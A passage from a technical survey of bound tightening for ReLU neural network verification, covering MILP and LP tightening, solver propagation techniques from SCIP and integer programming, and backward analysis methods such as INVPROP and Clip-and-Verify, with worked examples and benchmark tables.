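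A solver can also stop partway through a solve. A MILP solver maximising b tracks the best value found so far and a proved upper bound on b, which falls as the search goes on. If the bound reaches zero, the ReLU is inactive and the solver can stop. If the solver finds a solution with b > 0 and all earlier ReLUs are exact, that solution corresponds to a real input, so the maximisation can no longer fix the phase.

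It is also safe to stop the solver early, because the proved limit is a valid upper bound whenever the solver stops. The best solution found so far isn't guaranteed to be, because a better solution may exist. In *Computational Tradeoffs of Optimization-Based Bound Tightening in ReLU Networks*, Badilla, Goycoolea and colleagues (2023) allow up to an hour per bound and use the proved limit if the solver hasn't finished. If the solver reports no limit, they use a simple bound computed from the previous layer.

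Neurons in the same layer don't depend on each other's new bounds, so the verifier can process them in parallel, but it has to process the layers in order. With enough processors, the elapsed time depends on the number of layers and the slowest solve in each, while the total computation stays the same.

### When MILP bounds are worth the extra time

Badilla and colleagues compared LP and MILP bounds on 96 MNIST networks of four architectures, trained with a penalty on large weights and then pruned. The LP bounds were close to the MILP bounds and took considerably less time to compute. In the worst case, on a network with ten hidden layers of 100 neurons, the LP bound was twice the MILP bound. The relative gap grew exponentially from layer to layer.

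They then used the bounds in verification problems with a one-hour limit, excluding the time to compute the bounds. MILP bounds allowed the most problems to be solved to optimality, but LP bounds did better overall at getting within 1% of the optimum. Even very simple bounds worked about as well as the others on shallow networks, while MILP bounds gave the best results on the deepest networks. Badilla and colleagues suggest using simple bounds in the first layers, LPs in the middle layers and MILPs in the deep layers.

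Even a small average gap can determine whether a phase is fixed, as it does for b6. MILP bounds can therefore look much better when compared by the number of ReLUs they fix.

### A moving window of layers

*Bound Tightening using Rolling-Horizon Decomposition for Neural Network Verification* (Zhao, Hijazi and colleagues, 2024) limits the size of each MILP by including only the last few layers up to the neuron. With a window of two layers, the program for a neuron in the fourth layer covers the third and fourth layers, and the output bounds of the second layer replace the input constraints. The window then moves forward one layer at a time. Longer windows preserve more of the dependence between neurons but make the programs harder to solve. A window of one layer would give the same bounds as interval propagation.

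The tests used the fully connected MNIST networks from the annual verification competition, which have 256 neurons per layer. The window was two, three or five layers long for networks of three, five and seven layers. Each solve had a limit of 30 seconds and stopped early if it fixed the phase. After tightening, a MILP solver had to decide the query itself, with 20 minutes for both steps together. The table gives averages over 85 queries, except for the number decided:

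| Source of the bounds | Unfixed ReLUs | Width of bounds | Queries decided | Tightening (s) | Final MILP (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval propagation | 634 | 2,028 | 37 | 3.5 | 708.6 |
| CROWN | 302 | 96.2 | 62 | 3.5 | 345.9 |
| α-CROWN | 269 | 53.5 | 61 | 4.9 | 340.7 |
| MILPs over all earlier layers | 102 | 12.9 | 79 | 121.2 | 81.1 |
| MILPs over a window | 102 | 12.4 | 80 | 90.2 | 64.7 |

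MILP tightening left about a third as many unfixed ReLUs as CROWN, and it took less time than it saved on the final MILP. Most of the improvement comes from replacing CROWN with MILPs of either kind. Limiting each MILP to a window of layers tightens the bounds only slightly more, but makes the whole process about 1.3 times as fast as using MILPs over all earlier layers. (The paper gives 1.25, which matches the speedup of the final MILP alone.) Without time limits, the larger MILPs could never give looser bounds, so the bounds from the window are presumably slightly narrower on average because some of the larger MILPs ran out of time.

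The hardware in this comparison favours MILPs. Zhao and colleagues ran the window method on 512 CPU threads, two per neuron, so 90 seconds of elapsed time can use up to 13 hours of thread time. CROWN's bounds took 3.5 seconds on one GPU. On a desktop computer with a few cores, the window method could take longer than the final MILP it is meant to speed up. Even on Zhao and colleagues' hardware, the verifier decided more queries with the faster bounds when the total time was short.

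Window length can also greatly affect how many ReLUs are fixed. Zhao and colleagues compared lengths on a single hard query. A window of two layers fixed no ReLUs in the third and fourth ReLU layers, while a window of three fixed almost as many as the full-depth programs. The right length for other networks is an open question. Zhao and colleagues solved the query in under five minutes, although no complete verifier in the competition had solved it.

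### Choosing which ReLUs stay exact

Another way to make the programs easier to solve is to keep all earlier layers but encode only K of the ReLUs exactly, with a binary variable each, and relax the rest. In the worst case, solving such a program requires 2ᴷ LPs, however many ReLUs are relaxed. The hard part is choosing the K ReLUs that matter most for the neuron in question.

Liao, Genest and colleagues (2025), in *Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection*, choose them with the help of one LP. To bound a neuron from above, they first maximise it with every ReLU relaxed. In that solution, some ReLUs have outputs that are too high for their inputs. For a ReLU in the layer just before the neuron, the score is

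weight × (f − max(0, b)),

with f and b taken from the LP solution. For ReLUs further back, they estimate how correcting the output would change the layers in between. They prove that the score is never lower than the improvement from making that one ReLU exact. A ReLU with score zero therefore brings no improvement on its own.

A ReLU that scores zero may still matter in combination with others, as the running network shows. The LP for b6 has several optimal solutions, and simplex would return one at a corner, such as x1 = x2 = 1 with f1 = 2 and f2 = 1. At this corner, b1 = 2 and b2 = 0, so ReLU 1 scores zero and ReLU 2 scores 1. But the upper bound on b6 stays at 0.5 if the solver keeps only ReLU 2 exact, and falls to −0.5 only if it keeps both exact. The solver should therefore keep a minimum number of ReLUs exact, whatever their scores. Liao and colleagues do this, with 48 exact ReLUs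 for neurons in the second layer and fewer for deeper layers, where each program is larger.

On a convolutional network with 16,634 ReLUs, the new score needed 10 exact ReLUs to match the accuracy that a score adapted from branching rules reached with 22. An older rule, which uses only the previous layer and multiplies each weight by the width of the ReLU's bounds, needed 24 exact ReLUs to match the accuracy that the new score reached with 4.

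The effect on the bounds is gradual. For the third layer of a network with five layers of 100 neurons, Liao and colleagues report these average widths on one image:

| Exact ReLUs | Average width of bounds | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (LP only) | 1.76 | 2.6 |
| 5 | 1.53 | 15.7 |
| 10 | 1.37 | 22.5 |
| 15 | 1.25 | 24.5 |
| 20 | 1.15 | 42.1 |
| 23 | 1.09 | 70.0 |

Encoding twenty ReLUs exactly narrows the bounds by 35% and takes 16 times as long as solving the LPs. Encoding the last three exactly adds 28 seconds and narrows the bounds by another 5%. The bounds also depend on how accurately earlier layers were bounded. In a separate test on the same network, third-layer bounds were much tighter when the second layer's bounds also came from partly exact programs instead of LPs.

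Their complete verifier, Hybrid MILP, runs α,β-CROWN for 10 or 30 seconds and applies the partly exact programs to the images it leaves undecided. Liao and colleagues tested it on networks that are hard for case splitting, with the first 100 images of each test set. Refined β-CROWN, in the third column, computes exact MILP bounds for as many early neurons as it can and then splits. The table gives the share of undecided images and the average time per image:

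| Network | α,β-CROWN, up to 2,000 s | Refined β-CROWN | Hybrid MILP |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 5 × 100 | 50% (1,026 s) | 13% (92 s) | 13% (46 s) |
| MNIST, 5 × 200 | 46% (930 s) | 9% (80 s) | 8% (71 s) |
| MNIST, 8 × 100 | 58% (1,163 s) | 21% (102 s) | 15% (61 s) |
| MNIST, 8 × 200 | 54% (1,083 s) | 16% (83 s) | 8% (78 s) |
| MNIST, 6 × 500 | 50% (1,002 s) | too large | 10% (402 s) |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 20% (373 s) | too large | 11% (417 s) |

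On the smallest network, refined β-CROWN leaves as many images undecided as Hybrid MILP, so the improvement there comes simply from having accurate bounds for hidden neurons. Careful selection only halves the time there, but it matters more on deeper and wider networks, where refined β-CROWN can treat only a fraction of the neurons exactly or can't run. On an easy network with over 100,000 ReLUs, α,β-CROWN decided every image in about two seconds, leaving none for the MILP step.

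Liao and colleagues also ran Marabou 2.0 on the smallest network, with a limit of 10,000 seconds. It verified 28% of the images in an average of 6,200 seconds. A single MILP that encoded every unfixed ReLU exactly verified 40%, and Hybrid MILP verified 77%. The test doesn't show what partly exact programs would add to Marabou, because Hybrid MILP also had two GPUs for its first step and does no case splitting after computing the bounds.

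## Bound propagation in constraint programming and integer programming solvers

Solvers used individual constraints and linear programs to tighten bounds long before anyone verified neural networks. Constraint programming looks for values that satisfy constraints of any type, while mixed-integer programming optimises a linear objective under linear constraints, with some variables restricted to integers. Solvers in both fields alternate between splitting a problem and shrinking the ranges of its variables. *Accelerating Domain Propagation* (Sofranac, Gleixner and Pokutta, 2020) traces this range reduction to artificial intelligence research in the 1970s. Other fields have since rediscovered it under names such as constraint propagation, domain propagation and feasibility-based bound tightening.

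### Bounds consistency

A constraint is bounds consistent if, whenever any one of its variables is set to its lower or upper bound, the others can take values within their own bounds that satisfy the constraint. Constraint programming solvers have a procedure for each type of constraint, called a propagator, that tightens the variables' bounds towards bounds consistency. The ReLU rules given earlier are a propagator for f = max(0, b).

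A propagator works on one constraint and passes on only the new ranges, so the bounds can be loose even when every constraint is bounds consistent. The interval bounds of the running query are an example. The row for b4 allows b4 = 0.5, the upper bound, with f1 = f2 = 2. ReLU 1 allows f1 = 2 with b1 = 2, and the row for b1 allows b1 = 2 with x1 = x2 = 1. Every other bound passes the same kind of check, yet the true maximum of b4 is −1.5.

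### Activities and slack

Integer programming solvers propagate a linear constraint Σ aj·xj ≤ β through its minimum activity α, the smallest value its left side can take within the bounds:

α = Σ₊ aj·lj + Σ₋ aj·uj.

As before, Σ₊ runs over the positive coefficients and Σ₋ over the negative ones. The difference β − α is the slack. If it is negative, the constraint has no solution. Otherwise, no term can exceed its minimum by more than the slack, which gives

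xj ≤ lj + (β − α)/aj if aj > 0, and xj ≥ uj + (β − α)/aj if aj < 0.

The solver treats a ≥ constraint the same way, but uses the maximum activity. It treats an equation as a ≤ constraint and a ≥ constraint. For real variables, one pass over a linear constraint makes it bounds consistent. For integer variables, the solver also rounds the new bounds inwards.

The rule for tableau rows is the same calculation. The row xi = Σ Tij·xj implies xi − Σ Tij·xj ≤ 0, so

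α = l(xi) − Σ₊ Tij·u(xj) − Σ₋ Tij·l(xj)
xi ≤ l(xi) − α = Σ₊ Tij·u(xj) + Σ₋ Tij·l(xj).

The last expression is the bound in Reluplex's deriveUpperBound.

A constraint can shrink a variable's range only if its slack is smaller than |aj|·(uj − lj), the range of that variable's term. If a constraint has 100 terms with equal ranges, the slack must fall below 1% of the constraint's total range before any variable's range shrinks. Grimstad and Andersson use this argument to explain why bounds on a neuron rarely tighten the bounds on the previous layer when that layer is wide.

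### What mature solvers add

SCIP is an open-source solver that combines constraint programming with integer programming. *Constraint Integer Programming* (Achterberg, 2007) describes how SCIP avoids unnecessary propagation. SCIP stores each constraint's activity and adjusts it when a bound changes. If the lower bound of a variable with positive coefficient aj rises from l to l′, the minimum activity rises by aj·(l′ − l). In an ACAS Xu network, most hidden neurons feed 50 rows of 51 variables each. Adjusting the activities of those rows takes 50 multiplications, while recomputing them takes 2,550.

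When a bound changes, the solver also marks the affected constraints, and it propagates only marked ones. This works best when each variable occurs in few constraints. In a fully connected network, a change to one neuron's output marks every row of the next layer, so marking mainly saves work in other layers.

Sofranac and colleagues dropped the marks to run propagation on a GPU, which processes all constraints at once. A bound found in one round therefore isn't available to other constraints until the next. On 893 problems from MIPLIB, the standard test library for integer programming, the average number of rounds rose from 3.1 to 4.4, and one problem took 22 times as many rounds. The GPU version was still typically 10 to 20 times faster on reasonably large problems. In a feed-forward network, bounds would advance only one layer per round, so it is better to process the layers in order and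 only the rows within each layer in parallel.

SCIP also ignores small improvements. In Achterberg's version, it accepts a new lower bound l′ only if

l′ > l + 0.05·max(min(u − l, |l|), 1),

and it uses a matching rule for upper bounds. The rule prevents long series of tiny tightenings, but a verifier shouldn't copy it unchanged. Take the variant of the running query with b6 = f1 + f2 − 2.01 and ReLU 6 active. The first round gives f1 ≥ 0.01, which fixes ReLU 1 as active. SCIP's rule would reject this bound because it improves on 0 by less than 0.05. A verifier could use the threshold for other changes and always accept a bound that fixes a phase.

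Solvers can skip even more work on some types of constraint. A clause requires at least one of several true-or-false variables to be true, so it implies something new only when all but one are false. SCIP therefore watches only two unfixed variables per clause and ignores the clause until one of them becomes false. The technique comes from the SAT solver Chaff and requires no bookkeeping when the solver backtracks. It suits verifiers that learn clauses from refuted combinations of phases, as PICID does.

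### Probing

Probing sets a binary variable to 0, propagates, then does the same with 1, and keeps whatever follows in both cases. Suppose z is binary, x lies in [0, 10], and

x ≤ 6 − 4z and x ≤ 2 + 4z.

Propagation alone gives x ≤ 6, and a linear program that lets z take fractional values gives x ≤ 4, with the maximum at z = 0.5. Probing gives x ≤ 2, because the second constraint implies this bound when z = 0 and the first implies it when z = 1. If one value of z leads to a contradiction, the solver can fix z to the other. A bound that follows from only one value is still useful as an implication, such as "if z = 0, then x ≤ 2".

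Savelsbergh described these techniques in 1994 in *Preprocessing and Probing Techniques for Mixed Integer Programming Problems*. It also covers using bounds to improve coefficients. For example, in the MILP encoding of ReLU 6, lowering the upper bound from 1.5 to 0.5 turns f6 ≤ 1.5·z6 into the stronger constraint f6 ≤ 0.5·z6.

Probing needs two rounds of propagation for every binary variable. *Probing*, a page from an older manual for the commercial solver CPLEX, recommends using the technique selectively. On easy problems it may not save enough time to be worthwhile, while on difficult ones it can take very long at the start but still save more time later.

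### Making optimisation-based tightening cheaper

The per-neuron programs in the previous section come from optimisation-based bound tightening, which solves up to two linear programs per variable. *Three enhancements for optimization-based bound tightening* (Berthold, Gleixner and colleagues, 2017) presents ways to reduce this work in general nonlinear optimisation.

They first filter out solves that cannot improve a bound. If a known LP solution already has a variable at its upper bound, maximising that variable over the same constraints can't lower the bound. Suppose the running network starts with DeepPoly's bounds and the solver maximises b6. One optimal solution is x1 = x2 = 1 with f1 = 2 and f2 = 1. In this solution x1, x2, b1, f1 and b4 are at their upper bounds, so the solver can skip the five solves that would maximise them. The filter applies only to LPs. A MILP could still lower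 the upper bound of b4 from −0.5 to −1.5.

The order of the remaining solves affects how many pivots simplex saves by starting from the previous solution. With interval bounds, b4 has an upper bound of 0.5, and the filter doesn't remove its solve. But b4 always equals b6 − 1, so maximising b4 right after b6 takes no further pivots.

The third enhancement reuses the dual solution, the set of weights used to combine the constraints into a proof of the bound. For b6, the proof adds the upper edges of the triangles for ReLUs 1 and 2, which gives b6 ≤ x1 − 0.5 and therefore b6 ≤ 0.5. A solver normally keeps only the bound of 0.5, but Berthold and colleagues keep the whole inequality, which they call a Lagrangian variable bound, and propagate it throughout the search tree. If a later search state has x1 ≤ 0.5, the inequality gives b6 ≤ 0 and fixes ReLU 6 as inactive without solving another LP.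 This bound can be looser than one from a new LP, because the inequality still uses the triangles from the root.

In tests on a library of nonlinear problems, optimisation-based tightening made the solver 17% to 19% faster on average for hard instances, and the solver finished more instances. These figures don't separate the effects of the three enhancements. Weltge and Mueller implemented the technique for SCIP in *prop_obbt.c*, and version 9.2.4 still includes it.

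### What happens when solvers switch propagation off

Achterberg tested SCIP with all propagation in the search tree switched off. He also tested more frequent propagation of linear constraints, which by default ran only at every fifth level of the tree. The table gives the changes from the default for all test sets together and for four of them:

| Test set | Time, propagation off | Nodes, propagation off | Time, more linear propagation | Nodes, more linear propagation |
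|---|---|---|---|---|
| All sets | +17% | +20% | −6% | −9% |
| miplib | +6% | +1% | +3% | 0% |
| enlight | +104% | +183% | −42% | −59% |
| alu | +222% | +283% | −36% | −24% |
| fctp | −7% | −5% | 0% | −2% |

The average effect is modest, but without propagation the solver takes twice as long on enlight and three times as long on alu. Both sets contain combinatorial problems whose objective is unimportant or artificial. Achterberg suggests that LP-based techniques are weaker on such problems and that propagation matters more. A verification query has no objective, so the results on these two sets may be a better guide for verifiers than the average, although most of a verifier's variables are continuous.

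The default of every fifth level was too infrequent on most of these sets. SCIP 9.2.1 sets the frequency multiplier for bound tightening to 1 in *cons_linear.c*, so it tightens bounds every time it propagates linear constraints.

Many of the same deductions also run once before the search, in a stage called presolve. Achterberg, Bixby and colleagues (2020) call presolve a critical component of integer programming. In nonlinear optimisation, *Impact of domain reduction techniques in polynomial optimization* (2024) cites an analysis of three leading solvers that found that range reduction had a huge effect.

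### Tightening for ReLU networks inside larger problems

Grimstad and Andersson compared tightening procedures on ReLU networks that replace complicated functions in optimisation problems. They tightened the bounds once, before the search, and left any later tightening to Gurobi. In one experiment, Gurobi had to minimise the output of one network while a second network with the same inputs produced a given value. Each network had between 15 and 160 ReLUs. The table gives the average total time in seconds, including tightening, for five problems of each size. The time limit was 600 seconds for each problem and one second for each tightening MILP. Brackets show how many problems Gurobi solved if it didn't solve all five.

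| Inputs | Intervals | One LP pass | Repeated LP passes | MILPs up to the neuron's layer | MILPs over the whole network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 1.04 | 4.01 | 36.86 |
| 4 | 3.58 | 1.73 | 2.22 | 8.93 | 84.82 |
| 5 | 204.3 (4) | 143.6 (4) | 141.1 (4) | 108.8 | 319.9 |
| 6 | 433.3 (2) | 392.7 (2) | 306.8 (3) | 273.9 | 541.9 (3) |

The best procedure changes from intervals to LPs to MILPs as the problems get harder. With six inputs, MILPs covering the network up to the neuron's layer made the bounds 85% narrower than intervals did. The share of ReLUs fixed as inactive rose only from 3.4% to 4.2%, but the average optimisation time fell from 433 to 78 seconds. Narrower bounds also strengthen the MILP's starting relaxation. Grimstad and Andersson don't report how many ReLUs were fixed as active. MILPs covering the whole network gave slightly looser bounds than the smaller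 ones, presumably because more of them hit the one-second limit.

In the second experiment, ten networks modelled the wells and pipelines of an offshore oil field. The pressure at the end of each pipeline was fixed, which gave the solver an output condition. Gurobi had an hour for the optimisation, not counting the time for tightening.

On shallow networks with interval bounds, Gurobi still had a gap of 7.5% between the best solution and the proved limit after the full hour. Computing the bounds with MILPs that covered the network up to the neuron's layer took 19 seconds and let Gurobi finish in 2,383 seconds. Using MILPs over the whole network took 613 seconds, after which Gurobi needed 20 seconds.

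With deeper networks, Gurobi found a feasible solution only when the bounds came from the whole-network MILPs. Tightening took 10,161 seconds, and the optimisation then took 5. A limit of 60 seconds per MILP reduced the tightening time to 3,543 seconds and raised the optimisation time to 57. Grimstad and Andersson point out that the comparison favours the slow procedures, since tightening time doesn't count towards the one-hour limit. They consider such long runs worthwhile if the user will solve many similar problems with the same bounds. A verifier can reuse bounds only for queries within the input region for which it computed them. A very large region would loosen the bounds, as happened when Tjeng and colleagues reused one set for all valid images.

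The whole-network MILPs were also the only procedure to make much use of output conditions. On ten random networks, narrowing the allowed output from [−1, 1] to exactly 0 tightened their bounds by 24%, compared with less than 2% for every other procedure.

### What verifiers have adopted

Verifiers use the basic propagation rules. Reluplex applies them to tableau rows, and Marabou applies them in preprocessing. Grimstad and Andersson trace two ways of tightening a neuron's bounds, interval tightening and solving MILPs that model the network up to that neuron's layer, to earlier verification papers. A verifier that passes its query to a commercial MILP solver also gets that solver's presolve and propagation.

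Marabou's optional iterative propagation is a form of probing. Verifiers also skip some solves, usually based on a neuron's phase. Tjeng and colleagues stop tightening a neuron's bounds once its phase is fixed, whereas the filter of Berthold and colleagues checks whether a solve could improve the bound. A verifier could use both tests.

Reuse of dual solutions is harder to find in verifiers. None of the seven analyses that Wu and colleagues list for Marabou 2.0 is a counterpart to Lagrangian variable bounds. Marabou instead reruns DeepPoly at each new search state, which produces similar inequalities from the latest bounds. For b6, DeepPoly gives the same inequality as the LP, b6 ≤ x1 − 0.5, so storing the LP's inequality would add nothing at the root. Stored inequalities would be more useful where an LP gives tighter bounds than DeepPoly but takes too long to solve more than once, because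 the verifier could use them to keep tightening those bounds after each split without solving the LP again.

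## Reasoning backward from the output constraint

Interval propagation, DeepPoly and layer-by-layer linear programs compute bounds that hold for every allowed input. A verifier is only looking for counterexamples, so its bounds only have to hold for inputs whose output violates the property. Backward analysis uses the output constraint to rule out hidden-neuron values that no counterexample could produce. If it rules out every value of some neuron, there is no counterexample and the query is UNSAT.

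### The running query without a split

The earlier proof without splits, which combined DeepPoly with row tightening, already uses backward reasoning. DeepPoly fixes f4 = 0, so y ≥ 0.25 requires f6 ≥ 0.25 and therefore b6 ≥ 0.25. The row for b6 then gives f1 + f2 ≥ 2.75, so f1 and f2 are each at least 0.75, and ReLUs 1 and 2 are active.

From there, row tightening needed the bounds on x2 to reach a contradiction. A second DeepPoly pass finds one directly, because it replaces f1 + f2 with b1 + b2 = 2·x1. This gives b6 = 2·x1 − 2.5 ≤ −0.5, which contradicts b6 ≥ 0.25.

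Interval bounds alone are too loose for this backward argument. They allow f4 to reach 0.5, which satisfies y ≥ 0.25 by itself, so the constraint implies only that f6 ≥ −0.25, which is true of every ReLU output. The constraint gives no useful lower bound on f4 either, because f6 can reach 1.5. The verifier therefore has to run DeepPoly or split on ReLU 4 or 6 before it reasons backward.

### Bounds that hold for one query only

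The bound f2 ≥ 0.75 is guaranteed only for counterexamples to the property. It is false for most inputs to the running example network, such as x1 = x2 = 1, where f2 is 0. Shmuel and Katz make this condition explicit by defining a lemma of a query as a set of constraints that holds whenever the input lies in the allowed region and the output violates the property. If no input can satisfy a lemma, the query is UNSAT.

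Reusing such a bound for another property can produce a wrong proof. Suppose the next query is whether the second output, z, can reach 1.4. It can, because z = 0.5·|x1 + x2| + 0.5 equals 1.5 at x1 = x2 = 1. But if the verifier still has f1 ≥ 0.75 and f2 ≥ 0.75 from the first query, it will only consider inputs with x1 + x2 between 0.75 and 1.25. For those inputs z is at most 1.125, so the verifier would report UNSAT and miss the counterexample.

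Within one query, backward bounds are valid in the same search states as any other derived bounds. A verifier that stores bounds between queries should keep forward bounds, which depend only on the network and the input region, separate from backward ones.

### Alternating forward and backward passes

Marabou's forward-backward analysis comes from Wu, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Scalable Verification of GNN-Based Job Schedulers*. The paper verifies the job scheduler Decima. The analysis works as follows:

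1. A forward pass with DeepPoly bounds all neurons using the input constraint. If the output bounds already rule out a violation, the property holds.
2. A backward pass starts at the output and moves towards the inputs. For each neuron, it solves one LP for the lower bound and one for the upper bound. The constraints are the output constraint, the equations and ReLU relaxations of all later layers, and the current bounds on the neurons involved.
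3. The next forward pass propagates both the forward and the backward description of each layer, and intersects the results.
4. The passes alternate until some neuron has no possible value left or a round fixes no new phase. On Decima, this usually takes at most six rounds.

The backward LPs contain the layers after a neuron, whereas the per-neuron LPs described earlier contain the layers before it. The backward LPs are therefore smallest near the output and grow towards the input. The layers before the neuron affect them only through the bounds from the forward pass.

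On the running query, one backward pass after DeepPoly gives f1 ≥ 0.75 and f2 ≥ 0.75, and the second forward pass finds the contradiction. Once the backward pass has proved f6 ≥ 0.25, it has to mark ReLU 6 as active before it bounds b6. An LP that kept the old triangle, f6 ≤ (b6 + 2.5)/6, would give only b6 ≥ −1.

If the first pass used intervals instead of DeepPoly, the backward LPs would tighten nothing. With triangle relaxations built from interval bounds, y ≥ 0.25 implies f1 + f2 ≥ 0.5, but either f1 or f2 can reach 0.5 alone. The analysis would stop after one round because no phase would have changed.

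Wu and colleagues illustrate the successful case with a small network. The forward pass bounds one hidden neuron between −0.1 and 1, while the backward pass requires it to be between −7.5 and −1.5. The ranges don't overlap, so the property holds.

The method treats a ReLU's input b and output f as separate layers, so each ReLU can require four LPs per backward pass. A backward pass over an ACAS Xu network can therefore require up to 1,200 LPs, compared with at most 500 for a full forward pass of LP tightening. To save time, the solver can refine only some of the neurons.

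### Gains and running times on Decima

Wu and colleagues checked whether users can get a job scheduled earlier by overstating how much work it contains. Decima has 140 layers when written as an ordinary layered network, counting weighted sums and activations separately. The median number of activations was 5,845 for queries with five jobs and 10,997 for queries with ten. The activations are leaky ReLUs, which multiply negative inputs by a small constant instead of replacing them with zero, so they have two linear phases, as ordinary ReLUs do.

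Each query had an hour on 32 threads. If the bounds didn't prove the property, Gurobi solved the remaining problem as a MILP. The times below are averages over the queries that each version solved:

| Queries | Forward pass only | One backward pass | Repeated passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 jobs (66 queries) | 26 solved, 1,259 s | 46 solved, 677 s | 49 solved, 777 s |
| 10 jobs (232 queries) | 207 solved, 221 s | 224 solved, 206 s | 226 solved, 324 s |

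The first backward pass brings nearly all the gain. Repeating the passes solves five more queries but adds about two minutes to the average ten-job query. With a time limit under 100 seconds, the forward-only version is competitive because it solves some easy queries faster. Repeated passes overtake a single backward pass only when the limit exceeds about 1,000 seconds. When Wu and colleagues gave the 23 unsolved queries two hours each, a single backward pass solved one and repeated passes solved four.

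They also tested the bounds without Gurobi, on scheduler queries that allowed less exaggeration. DeepPoly alone proved none of the 298 queries, one backward pass proved 105, and repeated passes proved 119. On two MNIST classifiers with five and eight hidden layers of 100 neurons, the method raised the number of images verified out of 100 from 31 to 56 for the smaller network and from 24 to 46 for the larger one. The average time per verified image rose from about one second to two to four seconds.

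These tests ran the analysis before the search, so they don't show whether it is worth repeating at every search state, as Marabou does with its bound analyses. Marabou's closest match to this setup is its `--milp` mode, which Wu and colleagues describe in the paper on version 2.0. It preprocesses the query, runs the bound analyses and then passes the whole problem to Gurobi. Shmuel and Katz modify the forward-backward passes to turn their joint bounds on several neurons into bounds on individual neurons.

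### INVPROP: multipliers instead of an LP solver

*Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages* (Kotha, Brix and colleagues, 2023) extends back-substitution so that it can use the output constraint without an LP solver. Its algorithm, INVPROP, adds a multiple of that constraint to the quantity being bounded.

Every counterexample to the running property satisfies 0.25 − y ≤ 0. For any multiplier γ ≥ 0, adding γ(0.25 − y) to b6 can therefore only lower it:

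b6 ≥ b6 + γ(0.25 − y).

A lower bound on the right-hand side over all allowed inputs is then a lower bound on b6 for all counterexamples. With γ = 0 this is the ordinary forward bound, b6 ≥ −2.5. For other values of γ, DeepPoly's results f4 = 0 and f6 ≤ (b6 + 2.5)/6 turn it into

b6 ≥ b6 + γ(0.25 − (b6 + 2.5)/6).

At γ = 6 the b6 terms on the right cancel and leave b6 ≥ −1, the same bound that an LP gives with the old triangle. This bound makes the triangle for ReLU 6 smaller. Repeating the calculation gives b6 ≥ −0.25 and then b6 ≥ 0.125, so ReLU 6 is active after three rounds. The ReLU rules give b6 ≥ 0.25 in one step because they don't use the triangle. A solver that implements both methods could apply the ReLU rules first.

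In general, let N(x) be the network's output and let violations satisfy H·N(x) + d ≤ 0, with one row of H per constraint. For a neuron or input with value v(x), INVPROP computes a lower bound on

max over γ ≥ 0 of min over x of [v(x) + γ·(H·N(x) + d)],

where x ranges over the allowed inputs and γ has one entry per constraint. The method back-substitutes from the output and includes v on reaching its layer. Gradient ascent adjusts the multipliers together with the lower slopes of the unfixed ReLUs, which are tunable as in α-CROWN. For an upper bound, the method bounds −v from below.

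Bounds on a neuron now depend on later layers as well as earlier ones, so a single pass through the network isn't enough. INVPROP starts from forward bounds, works from the last layer back to the inputs, and repeats as long as the result improves. On one control problem, Kotha and colleagues found that repeating these passes made hidden-neuron bounds about 100 times tighter.

Their smallest example shows why input and output constraints have to be used together. An input x in [−2, 2] feeds two ReLUs with pre-activations x and x + 1, and the output is their sum, which is required to lie between 1 and 1.02. The input constraint alone puts the first pre-activation in [−2, 2]. The output constraint and the later layers, without the input constraint, give it an upper bound of 1.02. Using all the constraints gives [0, 0.01], because a negative x would make the sum less than 1, and for x ≥ 0 the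 sum is 2x + 1, which is at most 1.02 only when x ≤ 0.01.

### Large gains in control, small ones in robustness

INVPROP's largest gains were on a control problem. Kotha and colleagues used it to enclose all states from which a controller would steer a simple vehicle into an obstacle ten steps later. Their enclosure had 1.46 times the volume of the true set and took 18 seconds to compute. The previous method, ReBreach-LP, took 43 seconds and gave an enclosure about 4,000 times the true volume.

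On image classifiers the gains were much smaller. The next table gives the number of properties verified out of 50 on four MNIST networks, with the average time:

| Network | α,β-CROWN | α,β-CROWN with INVPROP |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 100 | 45 (7.4 s) | 45 (6.4 s) |
| 6 × 100 | 38 (6.7 s) | 39 (8.7 s) |
| 6 × 200 | 29 (5.4 s) | 30 (1.0 s) |
| 9 × 200 | 37 (3.2 s) | 40 (1.9 s) |

An older method, DeepSRGR, also uses the output constraint but requires an LP solver. It verified 31 properties on the 6 × 200 network, one more than INVPROP, but took over 6,000 seconds on average.

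Kotha and colleagues also tested a YOLO object detector with 167,000 neurons. α,β-CROWN verified 348 of 464 queries almost immediately. It verified 48 of the other 116 within five minutes each, and INVPROP raised this to 54.

The difference between the two applications probably comes from how much the input constraint excludes. In the control problem, the input region is the whole range of valid states, and only a small part of it leads to the obstacle. A robustness query starts from a small region around one image, so the forward bounds are already fairly tight.

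### Clipping the input region

A verifier can also use the output constraint to shrink the input region. Every neuron depends on the inputs, so one reduction can tighten bounds throughout the network.

On the running query, DeepPoly's root bounds give y ≤ (x1 + 2)/6. A counterexample must have y ≥ 0.25, so x1 must be at least −0.5. Rerunning DeepPoly with x1 in [−0.5, 1] gives tighter triangles and a new upper bound on y, which raises the lower bound on x1 to 0.25. A third run shows that y can't exceed 0.05, so the query is UNSAT, again without a split.

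This calculation reruns DeepPoly after every reduction, which takes too long on large networks. Zhou, Chavez and colleagues (2025) point out in *Clip-and-Verify* that GPU verifiers usually compute hidden-neuron bounds once at the start and then improve only the output bounds in each search state. Their method keeps the linear expressions from the first run and re-evaluates them over the smaller input region. For a network with hidden layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 neurons, this takes 0.3 seconds per search state, while a new propagation can take 10 seconds.

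The method takes its constraints from the output condition or from case splits. Back-substitution has already expressed these as linear inequalities in the inputs, so they require almost no extra work. Zhou and colleagues use them in two ways.

Relaxed clipping shrinks the range of each input. For one inequality, it uses the same formula as row tightening, takes time proportional to the number of inputs, and gives the smallest box that contains all allowed inputs satisfying the inequality. If even the most favourable corner of the input region violates the inequality, the verifier can close the search state immediately.

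Complete clipping leaves the input box unchanged and tightens each neuron's bound directly with a multiplier β. For one inequality, the best β is either zero or a value at which some input's coefficient becomes zero, so the solver can find it by sorting these values. In the earlier β-CROWN example, the best β is 0.5, which gave b5 ≥ 0.5. With several inequalities, the method adjusts one multiplier at a time. The resulting bound is always valid, but it can depend on the order of adjustment and may not be optimal.

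Zhou and colleagues compared complete clipping with Gurobi, which they limited to ten simplex iterations per solve. Clipping took 0.0028 seconds per round on a GPU and Gurobi took 2.47 seconds, with similar accuracy. On some benchmarks, Clip-and-Verify reduced the number of search states by up to 96%. Clip-and-Verify and INVPROP are now both part of α,β-CROWN.

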